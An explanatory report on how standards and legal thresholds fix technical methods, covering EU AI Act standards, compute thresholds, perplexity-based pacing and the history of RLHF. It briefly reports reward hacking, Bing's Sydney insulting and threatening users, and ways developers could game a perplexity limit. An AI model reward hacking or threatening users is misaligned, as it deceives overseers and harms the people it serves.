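Committees of experts, many employed by interested companies, write most technical standards and have to agree on the text. A committee can only include methods its members know and trust before drafting closes, which may be years before anyone has to follow the standard. NIST used a different process for its post-quantum algorithms, choosing them in a public competition that lasted eight years.

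### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes about three years over a typical standard. European standards go through similar stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length | Can a new method get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start, and on the scope | 3 months | Yes, if it fits the scope |
| Committee drafts | Experts write and revise the text | 1 to 2 years | Yes |
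| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on a full draft | 3 months, then several more to settle the comments | Only if a comment persuades the committee |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | 2 months | No |
| Publication | Editors prepare the final version | 1 to 2 months | Only in the next edition |

The best time to propose a method is while the committee is still writing drafts. After that, someone has to persuade members to reopen a text they have already negotiated. A major technical change can also require a second enquiry, which gives the committee a reason to save the change for the next edition.

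Work on a draft European standard for AI cybersecurity began on 5 November 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the enquiry dates as 15 May to 14 July 2026. The experts therefore had about 18 months to choose methods before outsiders had two months to object.

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group, so a committee can reach consensus without everyone agreeing. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes a hypothetical committee where civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The committee could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to address the objections.

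### Why a published method stays

A law can cite a specific edition of a standard by date, or omit the date so that the latest edition applies. Dated citations can last for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted many private standards in 1971, and some of its rules still cite editions from the 1960s.

Certification slows change too. Companies can hire an accredited auditor to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. ISO and IEC published one edition in 2013 and the next in October 2022, and companies then had three years to switch. A certificate based on the 2013 edition could therefore still be valid 12 years after that edition was published. Many customers require such certificates in their contracts, and auditors learn to look for particular evidence, so a company with a better but unfamiliar method has to convince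 both its customers and its auditor.

The law can also protect companies that follow a standard. Mueller and Yoo note that an American company sued for negligence can use its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, although this doesn't settle the case. A company that switches to a newer method before the standard changes may lose some of that protection, which would put it in the same position as the developers in the invented example of lock-in, who lost more than they gained by switching alone.

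### Headlamps

A design standard specifies the method or device that people must use, while a performance standard specifies only the result they must achieve. American headlamp rules were a design standard for more than 40 years.

In the 1930s, dirt and moisture got into headlamps and tarnished their reflectors. The sealed-beam lamp solved this by combining the filament, reflector and lens in one sealed unit, so every replacement came with a clean reflector. From 1940, state rules required new cars to have two round, seven-inch sealed beams, so a driver with a broken lamp could find a replacement almost anywhere. Federal rules replaced the state rules in the late 1960s and kept the sealed beam.

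European carmakers continued to use replaceable bulbs in lamps of almost any shape, and introduced halogen bulbs in the early 1960s. American regulators allowed four smaller round lamps in the late 1950s and rectangular ones in the 1970s, but these were still sealed beams of fixed sizes. In 1981 Ford asked for permission to use replaceable bulbs behind a lens shaped to fit the car, which would reduce air resistance. The regulator agreed in 1983, and the 1984 Lincoln Continental Mark VII was the first American car with these headlamps.

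The sealed beam was an improvement in 1940, and it's hard to say how much the rule later harmed drivers. American and European lamps also balanced road lighting against glare differently, so comparing accident rates would not isolate the effect of the sealed unit.

Something similar happened with adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle someone. By then the American standard was based largely on light measurements, but it was written for lamps with one fixed high beam and one fixed low beam. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, but the regulator didn't allow adaptive beams until 2022, about a decade after European drivers could buy them. A performance standard can therefore exclude a new method if its test was designed for an old one.

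### Passwords

In 2004 NIST published guidance on how federal agencies should verify people's identities online. Its performance target for the second of four security levels was that someone guessing a password online should have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of success over the password's life.

An appendix estimated the strength of passwords in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave 4 bits for the first character and 2 for each of the next seven, with a bonus of 6 if the rules required capitals and characters other than letters. An eight-character password therefore scored

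4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits

without those rules and 24 with them, which implied that the rules made it 64 times harder to guess.

Most organisations had no practical way to measure how guessable their users' passwords were, so they copied the rules about characters, which in practice turned the performance target into a design standard. Many also made people change their passwords regularly, often every 90 days, to give attackers less time to guess.

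Bill Burr, the guidance's main author, had wanted to study real passwords, but NIST's computer administrators refused to provide any, so he relied partly on a paper from the 1980s. Better data became available in 2009, when 32 million passwords stolen from RockYou, a maker of social-network apps, were posted online. Matt Weir and colleagues (2010) ran guessing attacks on leaked passwords and found that NIST's scores poorly predicted how well the passwords resisted them. People tend to satisfy password rules in predictable ways, such as choosing "Password1!".

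Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter (2010) tested the value of regular password changes using more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. If they knew an earlier password, they could guess a later one within about five tries for 17% of accounts. Attackers who had also stolen the university's password file could have found later passwords for 41% of accounts, in about three seconds each. Many people had changed only a digit or a symbol.

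NIST reversed its password advice in 2017. It recommended against requiring certain types of character, and against requiring password changes unless there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. Instead, it told organisations to check new passwords against lists of common and leaked ones.

Others took longer to change. Microsoft dropped regular password changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops must follow under their contracts with banks, required a change every 90 days, so a shop that took NIST's new advice could fail its payment audit. The standard's 2022 edition kept the 90-day rule only for accounts that were protected by a password alone and whose security was not continuously checked. In 2025 NIST changed its wording from "should not" to "shall not" for both of the old practices.

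Burr's guidance looks like second-degree path dependence, a choice that turned out badly but that he couldn't have known was wrong. The 2010 studies might have prevented it if they had appeared at least six years earlier, but research is typically sped up by only months. NIST took another seven years after the studies appeared to change its advice, so earlier research could also have helped by getting the old rules replaced sooner.

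### European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks and protect against attacks, among other things. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the European Commission to support a law. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider can use other methods, but must then show that they satisfy the law.

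Publishing a standard isn't enough to create this presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard for listing in the Official Journal only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the Act.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes repeated delays to the standards for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

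By late 2026 the main standards had reached very different stages.

| Subject | Progress |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Enquiry closed on 14 July 2026 |
| Human oversight | Enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | Project started on 4 August 2026 |

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the date for human oversight, and DIN also records the start of the accuracy project. If that project takes as long to reach enquiry as the cybersecurity project did, its enquiry will open in early 2028, after the first high-risk rules apply.

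CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, on quality management. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work. Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October.

To save time, the standards bodies adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in its enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then saves any comments for the next edition, which it starts preparing straight after publication. A new method therefore has to be in the draft before the enquiry opens to appear in the first edition. The quality management standard did have a final vote, however, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

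Short deadlines also affect who can influence the choice of methods. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee adopted strict time limits for settling comments. Anyone in a member country may comment during an enquiry, but only people who know what the committee is discussing can propose methods earlier. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that big technology companies dominated the committee and that its members and minutes were not public. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but asked it for more transparency (European Ombudsman, 2026).

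### What the drafts ask for

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) mostly describes a process. A provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider also writes a test plan, runs the tests, and keeps collecting information once the system is in use. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level.

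Much of the draft comes from older standards. It takes its definition of a risk management file from a 2019 standard for medical devices and several testing terms from a 2022 standard for software. A committee could adapt these well-known documents quickly, but they were written for products that usually behave more predictably than a large AI model.

The draft also calls for providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". The definition doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. New methods can qualify without a new edition of the standard, but only once they are widely accepted, so finishing a test early gives it more time to gain acceptance.

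The cybersecurity draft is more specific about methods. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers several kinds of testing:

- poisoning resistance testing, for attacks that tamper with the training data or model
- adversarial testing, which uses inputs designed to make the system fail
- confidentiality testing, for attacks that extract private data or details of the model
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
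- red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers.

These are categories of test, so a provider can use a new attack technique within one of them without waiting for the next edition. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is more flexible than the sealed-beam rule, though a provider may still prefer a measure its auditor already recognises.

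The categories could still direct attention to familiar dangers. The draft has about 11 pages on measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but only about a page on threats related to generative AI. The comparison is crude because many of the older attacks also work on generative models. But a provider could complete every listed test without checking for a danger that was unknown when the committee wrote the list.

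### The argument for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that AI governance should rely mainly on voluntary standards from private bodies. They accept that this would be imperfect, but compare it with regulation as it works in practice, where officials know less than the companies and take years to correct mistakes. Government design rules bind everyone even if they are flawed. Performance rules work well for problems like air pollution, which regulators can measure, but many AI risks are hard to quantify.

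With voluntary standards, companies can try several methods and keep the best. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Experts can also leave a standards body that isn't working. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers became frustrated with slow progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force and formed the World Wide Web Consortium.

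Companies can ignore a voluntary standard or write a weak one. Safety measures often cost money without making a product more attractive, unlike a better wireless connection. Large companies can also afford full-time standards specialists, while civil society groups often struggle to attend the meetings. Mueller and Yoo reply that the threat of regulation, lawsuits and public criticism gives companies a reason to adopt serious standards, and that large companies have too much influence over legislation as well. These pressures are weaker when outsiders can't tell whether a test is any good.

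Mueller and Yoo also warn against standardising too early. In the 1980s ISO designed a set of computer-networking standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), before engineers had much experience of what worked. Many governments backed it, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy compatible products. But OSI was too complicated, and the IETF's simpler protocols, which engineers had tested on working networks, became the basis of the internet. The US government dropped its requirement in 1995. Official status didn't save OSI from a rival already in use, so early use may help a safety test more than early publication.

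The case for competition is harder to apply to harmonised standards. They are voluntary, but only they give the presumption of conformity, so a company that uses a rival standard gives up that legal advantage. CEN's members must also adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Companies therefore have much less opportunity than they had with Wi-Fi to show that another method is better.

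### Whether slow drafting freezes old methods

A delay before the enquiry gives the committee more time to add newer methods to the draft. The quality management standard took about nine months from its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the committee would have had to settle its drafts by about mid-2024 to meet the original April 2025 deadline. The cybersecurity draft didn't reach its enquiry until May 2026, so researchers had nearly two more years to develop methods for it, but providers and the public had to wait longer for a standard.

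The methods in a standard get older between the end of the enquiry and the date when anyone has to use them. Nearly 17 months separate the end of the cybersecurity enquiry from the first high-risk rules in December 2027. If each edition had the same gap and then stayed in force for five years, its contents would be 1.4 years old when it took effect and 6.4 years old when the next edition replaced it, counting from the last day for comments. Their average age while in force would be 3.9 years. Replacing each edition after two years would reduce that average to 2.4 years.

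As with policy windows, developing a technique six months sooner gets it into a standard six months sooner on average, however far apart the editions are, unless the standard would otherwise adopt a worse method and keep it. Such lock-in is less likely where testers can switch techniques within a broad category.

Europe has hardly begun to standardise tests for dangerous abilities in the most capable models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, and pointed developers to a code of practice instead. The high-risk standards took more than three years from the Commission's request to the first publication. If general-purpose standards take as long, a test that doesn't exist yet could still be ready for the first drafts, but it would have to compete with the tests developers had got used to under the code.

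## Training compute as a legal threshold

The EU began regulating the most capable general-purpose AI models without a standard test for dangerous abilities. It decided which models to cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US government had chosen the same measure in October 2023, and state legislators have since copied it.

### Counting the operations

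A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

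6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

*Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks* gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Those figures imply about 3 × 10^23 training operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold for reporting in the 2023 US executive order on AI.

The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well, needs a separate count. Outsiders can also estimate the total from a company's chips. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would take about three months to reach 10^26 operations.

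### Why lawmakers chose it

Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a regulator can ask for precautions in advance. Compute was also a reasonable guide to ability, since Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that language models' prediction errors fall predictably as compute rises. A high threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford enough chips to reach it.

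No capability test was ready to serve as a legal threshold when President Biden issued his executive order in October 2023. The order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it directed NIST to start developing benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The drafters evidently wanted such tests. Even if one had been ready, it might have supplemented the compute threshold rather than replaced it, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

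The thresholds were guesses about where danger might begin. No known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, and outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, later found there was still little analysis of how many models would pass each threshold.

### The numbers in each law

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | How the number can change |
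|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | The Commerce Department could replace it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025 | The European Commission can amend it, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A state department recommends changes each year, and legislators decide |
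| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The number is in the statute, which legislators last amended in March 2026 |

The EU AI Act's threshold is the most flexible. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. According to the Act's preamble, the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

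New York has already changed its definition once. The Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if they cost over $5 million (Mondaq, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The amended definition has only the 10^26 test (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer can therefore distil a frontier model into a cheaper one that falls outside the definition.

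The order introduced the 10^26 threshold as a stopgap, but the threshold has remained in use since the order was revoked. California's 2024 AI safety bill also used it. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties and uses the same threshold.

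Switching costs can't explain this, because changing an exponent is easy. Legislators may have copied a familiar figure, or kept it because it affected few companies and so met little resistance. Many of the referendum measures in Freitas-Groff's study lasted because people forgot about them. California's yearly review should at least stop people from forgetting the number, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

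### More ability from each operation

Since 2023, developers have found ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and the gains may differ between abilities.

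Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between compute and ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when frontier developers turned to this method. The American state laws count all operations spent on reinforcement learning equally, even though some add much more ability than others.

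Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when people use it, so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times. This compute does not count towards a training threshold, so the model's legal status stays the same.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's competitors keep such figures secret, and public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. The disclosed counts include reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

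### What a smaller model escapes

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25, and the second model is better at breaking into computer networks.

In California, the company is a large frontier developer because it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its revenue exceeds $500 million. But its main duties concern only its frontier models. It must publish a safety framework for the larger model, publish a report when it releases that model, and tell the state about serious incidents involving it. None of these duties covers the smaller model. The law also protects the company's employees who report a breach of the law or a danger, but the danger must involve a frontier model. New York's amended Act divides the duties similarly.

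If the company had trained only the smaller model, neither state would treat it as a frontier developer at all, however large its revenue.

The EU would presume that both models pose systemic risk. The company would have to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations still have some duties, such as providing technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

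IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the view of Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that this gap has already left one incident outside the rules, because they relied on 10^26 FLOPs alone. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Compute as a first filter

These examples are evidence against a threshold of 10^26, but less clearly against compute thresholds in general. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and should decide on safeguards based on what those models can do. For this purpose, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the harmless model only goes through a few unnecessary tests, while the dangerous one may never be examined. That favours a low threshold, with a power to add models that fall below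 it, as in the EU.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

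If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, efficiency gains will cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 27 months. A yearly review could keep up, provided legislators acted on it. But each cut would also extend the law to more models that are no longer close to the frontier, unless the law excluded them some other way.

### Rules for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the largest AI developers as organisations, with the rules triggered by something like their spending on AI research. A company couldn't then escape regulation by training a dangerous model more efficiently, and the rules could cover what it does with models before release. Choosing the trigger is difficult, though. One based on revenue could miss a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing, and one based on AI spending could include a large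 bank that doesn't develop frontier models.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer by how much it had spent on training frontier models. The amendment uses revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The revenue test still applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

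Other proposals would measure what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would go further and limit the share of computing that a company uses for research on making its models more capable. In their illustrative example, that share is 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. Such a cap would cover the experiments that produce better algorithms, which a count of each model's training operations leaves out. Auditors would have to check how companies classified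 their computing, and some of it is hard to classify. For instance, the computing that serves customers can also produce training data.

### Pachocki and Kaplan on pacing

A related disagreement concerns how to pace AI development, or slow it so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this but did not settle how to measure the pace. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen before.

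A language model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's average loss on OpenAI's internal code as about 0.99. Its perplexity was therefore about 2.7, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

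Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after they meet a stated milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike compute, perplexity improves when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm. OpenAI's figures suggest this difference matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the company's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 and by about 0.16 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

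Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in the same data, perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Perplexity does not capture those gains, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow them. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a product of how OpenAI measured it.

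Kaplan replied to Pachocki in an article on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train the next model. He thinks a full pacing scheme would have to address these problems, and he offered to work on shared measures.

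In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share both concerns and add that companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from legitimate design choices. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared set of test data, though Pachocki's proposal didn't name anyone to judge compliance.

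They still support a perplexity limit, partly because they expect people to improve it after it is in place. The 10^26 threshold is a reason for caution, since the executive order also allowed for a better definition, but state legislators copied the number instead.

Developers had not agreed on a measure by early December, but the White House accord requires minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, ten weeks after Pachocki's article. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that discussing perplexity could help to meet the accord's goals. One advantage of perplexity, as with compute in 2023, is that developers already measure it.

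## Human feedback as the default method of alignment training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the usual way to train AI assistants, although no law or standard required it and companies could drop it at any time. If its early arrival had lasting effects, they must have come from things like experience, software and customers' habits.

### How people's judgements train a model

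RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good result but can't write a program to score it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Their choices trained a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which clip people will prefer. The robot then practised whatever earned a high predicted reward. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

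The reward model gives each clip a score *r*. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

*e*^(*r*_A) / (*e*^(*r*_A) + *e*^(*r*_B)),

which is 73% if A scores one point more than B. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work in a similar way.

Researchers had been learning rewards from human rankings since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for modern neural networks, with people judging less than 1% of what the system did.

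OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate the answers in this collection.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
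3. The model answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The 40 contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. These comparisons measure the combined benefit of all three steps, so they don't show how much the reward model added to simple imitation. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers.

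ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained on conversations using much the same method. According to one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released assistants trained with RLHF.

### What grew up around it

Companies that supply human judgements benefited from this. OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which used to specialise in labelling images for self-driving cars. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI.

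Developers also reuse judgements that others have published. The three models described in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) all relied on a public collection called HelpSteer3 and on votes from a website where people compare chatbots.

Staff had to learn a lot by trial and error. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that using RLHF both with and without letting the model reason before answering slightly improved some test scores, but made the model so much worse at following instructions that the team used only the reasoning mode. Engineers also had to learn to spot reward hacking, where a model finds answers that score well without being good.

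Customers are now used to assistants that follow instructions, keep a polite tone and refuse some dangerous requests. A developer whose model only continued text would have trouble selling it.

This looks like the increasing returns in Arthur's model, but much of the investment was just as useful for other methods, so it did less to keep RLHF ahead. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes working with annotation companies on mathematics and science problems for training that needs no human preferences. Nvidia's software separates the part that scores answers from the part that updates the model, so an engineer can replace a reward model with a simple program without changing the rest.

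### Christiano's view of his own work

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, he defended that work against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does. He wanted a basic method working so that researchers could see how it failed and move on to better ones. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

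Christiano was confident that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, but he didn't estimate how much later that would have been. He did estimate his effect on AI progress as a whole, guessing very roughly that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano also believed that doing the work early had steered people away from cruder tricks and towards a cleaner method that lets developers choose what to reward. This claim about path dependence is harder to support than the claim about timing. He thought that if companies had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

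One critic in the comments thought Christiano had greatly underestimated the effect. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT with roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also argued that the only other company to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow, an assistant trained with RLHF, in September 2022. One of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Three companies therefore had the method before ChatGPT came out, but all three had learned it partly from the same small group of people, so this is weaker evidence of independent discovery than Newton and Leibniz both developing calculus.

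Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that imitating good conversations would have worked about as well. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, provided a possible test in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened some of its users. The commentator Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that the next best method wasn't good enough for a commercial product. Someone else in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* answered that Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is only one product, and how it was trained is uncertain, so it can't show whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF.

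Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He is surely right about "sooner," although his head start was less useful than he had hoped. He had wanted to move on to methods such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but these needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Whether things happened "in a different way" depends on what became of the alternatives.

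### Three alternatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in May 2023, uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but has no separate reward model. It keeps a copy of the language model from before this training, and defines the reward for an answer as

β × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old),

where *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to that answer, and β is a constant that controls how far the new model can drift from the old one. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula turns the problem into ordinary training on pairs of answers. The model learns to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before.

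Meta used PPO for Llama 2 in July 2023 and DPO for Llama 3.1 a year later, so a large developer could evidently change algorithms between one model and the next.

Another alternative replaces the human judge with an AI model. Anthropic published an early version, constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a written principle, such as avoiding help with crimes. Its choices then train a reward model, as people's choices would. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a variant in which the AI judge supplies the reward directly. People still write the principles but no longer have to compare thousands of answers. Anthropic still has a written constitution for its models.

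The remaining alternative is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. This idea is older than learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning had long used video game scores, and the 2017 work on human preferences was meant for tasks without such a score. The method became prominent for language models in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the method is attractive because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder for a model to exploit than a learned reward model.

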